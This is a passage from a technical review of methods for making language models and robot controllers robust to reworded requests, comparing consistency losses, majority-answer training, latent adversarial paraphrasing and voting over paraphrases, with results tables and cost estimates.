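The results for paraphrases alone are less favourable. The table compares plain augmentation with PPCL, each using one paraphrase per utterance.

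| Dataset and task | Score lost to paraphrases | Share recovered by augmentation | Share recovered by PPCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, intents | 8.6% | 31% | 57% |
| MASSIVE, slots | 16.1% | 45% | 60% |
| ATIS, intents | 7.9% | 17% | 39% |
| ATIS, slots | 14.0% | 36% | 77% |
| Snips, intents | 8.4% | 34% | 44% |
| Snips, slots | 41.1% | 29% | 30% |

The consistency term helped in every row, though by only one point for slots on Snips. But on MASSIVE, the larger set of 50,000 paraphrases matched PPCL on intents (57%) and beat it on slots (74% against 60%). PPCL's advantage for paraphrases was that it needed about an eighth of the data. This matters mainly when people have to check the paraphrases or when training is expensive, since a language model can write tens of thousands of paraphrases for a few dollars.

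PPCL did better on word swaps. On MASSIVE, it recovered 73% of the lost intent accuracy and 85% of the lost slot score for synonyms, and 47% and 62% for sound-alikes. On ATIS and Snips, it recovered at least 89% of the lost slot score for both kinds of swap, and all of the lost intent accuracy except for synonyms on ATIS (69%). Word swaps are probably easier because the number and order of words stay the same, so the original slot labels still fit and the consistency term can compare the outputs position by position.

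Labeling errors may account for part of the 41% loss on Snips slots. Software assigned the slot labels for the paraphrased test sentences, and every model that Qiang and colleagues fine-tuned lost 39% to 46% on this task. If some of those labels are wrong, no training method can recover that part of the loss.

Without cross-entropy on the reworded examples, the consistency term recovered only 5% to 13% of the lost intent accuracy on MASSIVE and 6% to 19% of the lost slot score. One possible reason is that the divergence cannot exceed 0.69, so the consistency penalty levels off as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, while cross-entropy keeps growing.

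These tests are also favourable, since the same methods produced the rewordings used in training and testing. Qiang and colleagues tuned the three weights separately for each dataset.

### Training on the majority answer

A developer with no labels at all can use the model's own answers instead. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, start with an unlabelled example and several prompts that ask for the same judgement in different words. Their method has four steps:

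1. The model answers every version of the prompt.
2. If more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the training label for all versions. Otherwise the method skips the example.
3. Among the versions that produced the majority answer, the method selects those where the model was most confident, measured by the gap between the score of that answer and the score of the best alternative.
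4. Training raises the probability of the majority answer under every version. It also pulls the output distributions of the remaining versions towards the average of the confident ones.

If seven of ten wordings of an alarm request produce "set alarm" and three produce "create calendar entry", the model trains on "set alarm" for all ten. An earlier method, swarm distillation, trains the model to bring its answer to each wording closer to its answers to the others, including the wrong ones.

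Hejabi and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 11 datasets, covering tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the end of a story. Each dataset had 4 to 15 prompt templates. *Agreement* is the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead the model to the same answer on the same example.

| Training | Change in agreement (points) | Change in F1 (points) |
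|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Majority answer as the label | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| Majority answer plus alignment (Flip-Flop Consistency) | +11.6 | +8.9 |

Most of the gain came from training on the majority answer. The alignment in step 4, which is the actual consistency term, raised F1 by half a point but did not improve agreement.

In a test of unseen wording on four datasets, models were trained on 5 or 10 templates and tested on 5 others. Both F1 and agreement improved on the held-out templates. More training templates usually helped, though results on one dataset were slightly worse with ten. All the templates came from a single public collection, and they reword only the instructions around an example, not the example itself, which is the part that changes when a user rewords a request.

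### Searching for rewordings inside the model

Some paraphrases lower the quality of a model's answers far more than others, but they are hard to identify in advance. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tested whether they could be identified from the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and output. Across 100 queries with ten paraphrases each, the paraphrase that produced the worst answer tended to have a hidden state far from that of the original query. The correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was modest, at 0.36.

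Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, therefore does not write paraphrases. It changes the hidden states directly, in two alternating loops. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and looks for a change $\delta$, added to the hidden states at one layer, that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon.$$

$J_0$ is the loss on the correct response without the change $\delta$ to the query, and $J_\delta$ is the loss with it. The inner loop thus moves the query as far as possible while keeping the correct response almost as probable as before. The outer loop then holds $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to give the correct response despite the change. The method adds no computation when the model is in use, so users don't wait longer.

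The limit $\epsilon$ stands in for preserved meaning. Fu and Barez reason that a true paraphrase should not raise the loss much, but a change that barely raises the loss need not be a paraphrase, and nobody can read $\delta$ to check what it means. Because $\epsilon$ caps the rise in loss, it also rules out the changes that do the most immediate damage. The inner loop instead finds distant points, and distance is only a rough guide to harm.

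A language-model judge compared each model's response with GPT-4's to test the method. The worst-case win rate, shown in the table as a percentage, uses the least successful wording of each query, so a model scores well only if it competes with GPT-4 on every wording.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Added paraphrases | Consistency loss | Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
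| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

The method gained about 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. It clearly beat adding paraphrases only on Llama 2, where the test had 40 queries, so each query was worth 2.5 points. In a separate set of tests, the method scored 5.0 on Llama 3 instead of 2.0, so differences between runs or settings may be larger than most of the gains. The best-case win rates were between 37% and 50%, so the choice of wording still mattered a great deal.

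Developers can also search for difficult paraphrases in ordinary text, which people can read and check. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases that kept the meaning made it more accurate across different wordings of factual questions. The model improved mainly because it failed less often on some of the wordings, not because it learned new facts.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

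Rewarding a model for agreement can teach it to give the same wrong answer across wordings. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, Flip-Flop Consistency raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's agreement from 59.5% to 65.1% but lowered its F1 from 35.4 to 29.8. The majority answer is a good training label only if the model is usually right. In the Qwen experiment, 94% of the validation examples had a majority answer, but those answers scored only 59.5 on F1.

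PPCL has some protection because its cross-entropy terms use real labels, but its consistency term is only valid if the two sentences mean the same thing. If a generator changes the time in an alarm request, ordinary augmentation trains the model on one wrong label. PPCL does too, and also penalises the model for making different predictions for the two requests.

A model can also be consistent because it ignores the words. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested for this by giving simulated robot arms the command for a different task from the one the scene was set up for. On a group of tasks that involve putting an item in a basket, one controller, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed the original task 96% of the time, because the scene was enough to identify it. Paraphrases barely affected its performance on those tasks, but this is weak evidence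 that it understands language.

### A consistency term against augmentation alone

The same study directly compares a consistency term with plain augmentation. Li and colleagues used the original OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned the bowl-moving tasks from ten fixed commands. Unlike OpenVLA-OFT, it depended almost entirely on the command. They trained it further on the same demonstrations, replacing the commands with 210 paraphrases.

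In the consistency version, the model predicted an action for each scene twice, once with the original command and once with a paraphrase, and the loss included the divergence between the two predictions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in 250 attempts.

| Further training | Original commands | Paraphrases | Held-out paraphrases | Command for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
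| None | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Original commands only | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | – |
| Paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |
| Paraphrases and consistency term | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 4.8 |

Training on paraphrases removed the loss caused by rewording, but the same amount of training on the original commands did not. The low scores in the last column indicate that the robot was still following its command.

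The consistency term had no measurable effect. Compared with training on paraphrases alone, success changed by −2.0 points on paraphrases (95% confidence interval −7.2 to +3.2) and by −2.4 points on held-out paraphrases (−8.0 to +3.2). These intervals are too wide to rule out a small gain or a larger loss. The version with the consistency term also used the original command for half of its training. A closer comparison is a version trained on the same mixture without the term, which completed 78.4% of the paraphrased tasks. The term appears to help slightly relative to that version, but the difference is still within the uncertainty.

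Li and colleagues explain the result by noting that augmentation already brings the predictions for two wordings together, because it trains both towards the same correct action. The divergence between the predicted actions for an original command and a paraphrase was 6.62 nats for each part of an action before the extra training, and 0.06 after training with the consistency term.

The held-out paraphrases are more conversational than the training paraphrases, but the same language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote both. The test therefore covers a new style but includes no commands written by people.

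The augmented robot may also have learned to ignore real differences between commands. A language-model judge had accepted all 240 paraphrases used in the tests, but one of the researchers judged that 78 of them had changed the task. On the bowl tasks, those 78 barely reduced the augmented robot's success. The researcher may instead have been too strict, and Li and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

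A larger comparison on text points to the same conclusion. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) reproduced PPCL on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets, each with several instruction templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with tasks not seen in training. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct text.

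Simply training on varied templates, with one template per batch, was the most reliable way to raise the score on the worst template. That score rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.31 to 0.45 for the smaller Qwen model. Training about as long on a single template reached only 0.24 and 0.35, so most of the gain came from the variety.

PPCL usually did no better than these simple methods, though it gave the best accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On new examples of the training tasks, it made the Llama models' answers more alike across templates than any other method did. It lost this advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where it made the smaller Llama model less consistent than the other methods that trained on several templates. Varied templates alone cut the divergence by a factor of two to five on the training tasks.

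The weight of the consistency term mattered little between 0.1 and 10, but a weight of 100 lowered the smaller Qwen model's average score from 0.51 to 0.35.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested CoIN, which seems to address the worry about ignoring real differences in meaning. It trains the model to give similar hidden states to prompts that mean the same, and different hidden states to prompts that look similar but mean different things. During training, CoIN compares the hidden states after the model has read the correct answer, and there it separated the prompts well. At the end of the prompt, before any answer, it separated them hardly better than the other methods did. In use, the model has only the prompt, so it lacks this separation when it begins to answer.

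With every method, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance. These templates reword instructions for classification and short-answer tasks, so the figure may not apply to requests to an assistant.

These findings need not contradict the gains that Qiang and colleagues reported. PPCL's advantage over plain augmentation was largest with one paraphrase per utterance. With several, plain augmentation matched PPCL on intents and beat it on slots. The robot had 21 paraphrases of each command, and Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on several templates for every dataset. Pairing wordings in training seems most useful when paraphrases are scarce, and generators have made them plentiful.

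### Rewording at the time of use

Developers can also reword the user's request when it arrives, without changing the model. BINDIntent does this by replacing an unfamiliar object name with one the household agent has seen. *Paraphrase and Aggregate with Large Language Models for Minimizing Intent Classification Errors* (Yadav, Tang and Srinivasan, 2024) presents *PAG-LLM*, in which a language model writes several paraphrases of the request, classifies them and the original, and combines the answers according to its confidence in each.

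Suppose the model classifies "i need to be up at five am this week" as a calendar entry with a confidence of 0.5. It classifies two paraphrases, "wake me up at five am this week" and "set an alarm for five am this week", as alarm requests with confidences of 0.9 and 0.95. Adding the scores gives 1.85 for the alarm and 0.5 for the calendar, so the assistant sets an alarm.

The method cut classification errors by 22.7% on CLINC150 and by 15.1% on Banking77. It helped most with requests where the model was uncertain, and it also reduced the number of answers that named an intent not on the list.

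Voting works less well when a model has learned from only one wording. Li and colleagues gave the original OpenVLA several versions of each command and had the robot carry out the predicted action closest to all the others. With three paraphrases and no original command, the robot completed 53.2% of its tasks, compared with 47.6% for a single paraphrase and 85.6% for the original command. Even when the original was one of four versions, it completed only 68.8%, because the chosen action often came from a paraphrase.

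Their explanation separates two kinds of error. Let $b_k$ be the systematic error that wording $k$ causes and $\varepsilon_k$ a random error that averages zero. The expected squared error of the average of $K$ actions is then

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} b_k \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\lVert \varepsilon_k \rVert^2.$$

The second part shrinks as $K$ grows. The first shrinks only if the systematic errors cancel. A language model that has read many phrasings may make different mistakes on different wordings. The robot's paraphrases seem to have shared an error that voting could not remove. Randomly sampling four of the robot's responses to a single paraphrase gave 58.0% success, which was at least as good as voting over three paraphrases.

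After the robot had trained on paraphrases, voting over different wordings made no significant difference. The training took about an hour and was needed only once. Voting over four wordings made every decision take about three times as long as a single query, even when the researchers processed the wordings together.

Asking the model to rewrite a request in words it prefers can make results worse. In Fu and Barez's tests, this lowered the average win rate from 15.4% to 6.7% for Llama 3 and from 12.6% to 7.4% for Mistral. Matching a paraphrase to the nearest known command is safer, but it works only with a fixed list of commands, and a wrong match makes the robot do a different task. Li and colleagues identified the right command this way for 95.5% of their paraphrases, but for only 76% of the bowl commands whose sentence structure had changed.

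To classify a request's intent by voting over the original and four paraphrases, PAG-LLM needs six calls, one to write the paraphrases and five to classify the versions. If each call costs a tenth of a cent, an assistant that handles a million requests a day would cost $6,000 a day instead of $1,000. The paraphrases can be classified at the same time, but the user still has to wait for the model to write them. A developer could save most of the $6,000 by classifying the original request first and paraphrasing it only when the model's confidence is low. If that happened for one request in ten, the daily bill would be about $1,500.
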